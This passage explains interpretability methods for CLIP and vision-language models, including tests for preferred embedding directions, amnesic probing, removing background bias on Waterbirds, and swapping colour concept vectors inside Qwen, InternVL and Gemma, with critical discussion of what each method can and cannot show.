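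Zhao and colleagues estimated what these numbers would be without preferred directions by rotating each embedding separately by a random amount, keeping its length, and repeating the calculation many times. Both numbers were clearly above the range from the rotated data for CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, but not for its embeddings of white-noise images. The p-values for white noise were 0.62 and 0.81, which means that data with no structure would give results at least as extreme 62% and 81% of the time.

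The test rules out only a completely featureless cloud. ImageNet contains 1,000 kinds of thing, and clusters of similar photographs would be enough to create preferred directions. The calculation also uses no labels, so the result would be the same whatever groups a researcher had in mind, and it cannot show whether one of the axes corresponds to colour. To check that, a tester could find the axes on one set of images and see whether their values on another set follow the colour labels more closely than randomly assigned labels.

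### Removing and replacing concepts

Even if a direction separates matte from glossy surfaces, the model may not use it. Control tasks can show whether a probe relies on memorised labels, but not whether the model uses the information. One way to test this is to subtract the direction from the embeddings, as Shang and colleagues did with words when shortening their list, and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. A new probe may still find the concept along another direction, so the tester repeats the process until new probes do no better than chance. For comparison, the tester removes the same number of random directions, since any removal can damage the representation.

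In the earlier three-dimensional example, only the second number separated matte from glossy photographs, and that number was zero for both words. Setting it to zero for every photograph would reduce a probe to guessing but leave the photographs' similarities to the two words unchanged.

If the output changes, the model uses something that the direction encodes, but this may not be the concept the researcher named the direction after. For example, a direction for wooden toys that also encodes grass would affect any answer that depends on grass.

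CLIP uses some directions that are irrelevant to the task being tested. Trager and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. They averaged the text embedding for each kind of bird over descriptions of both backgrounds, which cancels the background component. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, and average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, averaging over descriptions of men and women raised the worst group's accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9%, but average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

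Replacing one concept with another is a more specific test than removing a concept, because the model should give a particular new answer. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* with versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, which answer questions about images in words. To get a vector for red, they averaged the internal vectors from pictures of a single red shape in many positions and subtracted the overall average. They did the same for five other colours and for combinations of colour and shape. For comparison, they also took vectors from trained probes.

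To change red into blue, they applied the following step to every visual token $h$, using red and blue vectors of length 1:

$$
h'=h-(h\cdot v_{\text{red}})\,v_{\text{red}}+(h\cdot v_{\text{red}})\,v_{\text{blue}}
$$

If a token has a red component of 3, the step removes it and adds a blue component of the same size. A token with no red component does not change. In one example, Qwen fluently described a photograph of a red rose as showing a blue one. The vectors came from drawings of simple shapes, so this success on a photograph suggests they capture more than the style of the drawings. The researchers also tested the method on 60 photographs, ten for each colour. Vectors from averages were consistently more reliable at changing the answers than vectors from probes. A direction that classifies well may therefore poorly reflect what the model uses.

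Savietto and colleagues then compared the angles between these vectors with the models' errors. In tasks that involved searching for an object among others and judging how similar colours were, the models made more errors or had lower confidence when the concepts' vectors were more similar. Interference is one possible explanation. If the vectors for red and orange have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a token with an orange component of 3 and nothing else also has a red component of 1.2, so the model could mistake some of the orange for red.

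The correlation doesn't establish that similar vectors cause the model to confuse colours. Red and orange look alike, which could make their vectors similar and, separately, make the task harder. The cosine similarities also depend on which average the researchers subtract, as with the weights of a probe. A stronger test would push the vectors for two colours apart inside the model, without changing the images, and check whether the model confuses those colours less often.

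The researchers also report that the vectors for combinations separate into colour and shape. But with six colours and six shapes, one of their methods reduces the 36 vectors to ten dimensions, the number an additive model would need, and discards the rest. Additive structure in those vectors would therefore be partly a product of the method. Taking simple averages doesn't impose this structure.

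Successful replacement shows that the vectors for red and blue affect the answers. It doesn't show that the model groups them as colours, because a researcher could also calculate vectors for "red" and "round" and exchange those. Comparing exchanges within a group with exchanges across groups would test the grouping. In a picture of a red square, replacing red with blue should change the colour in the model's description but not the shape. Replacing red with round should leave the model without a clear colour and with two conflicting shapes. If replacements within a group were no cleaner than replacements across groups, the vectors could still be real, but the grouping would come from the researcher rather than the model.
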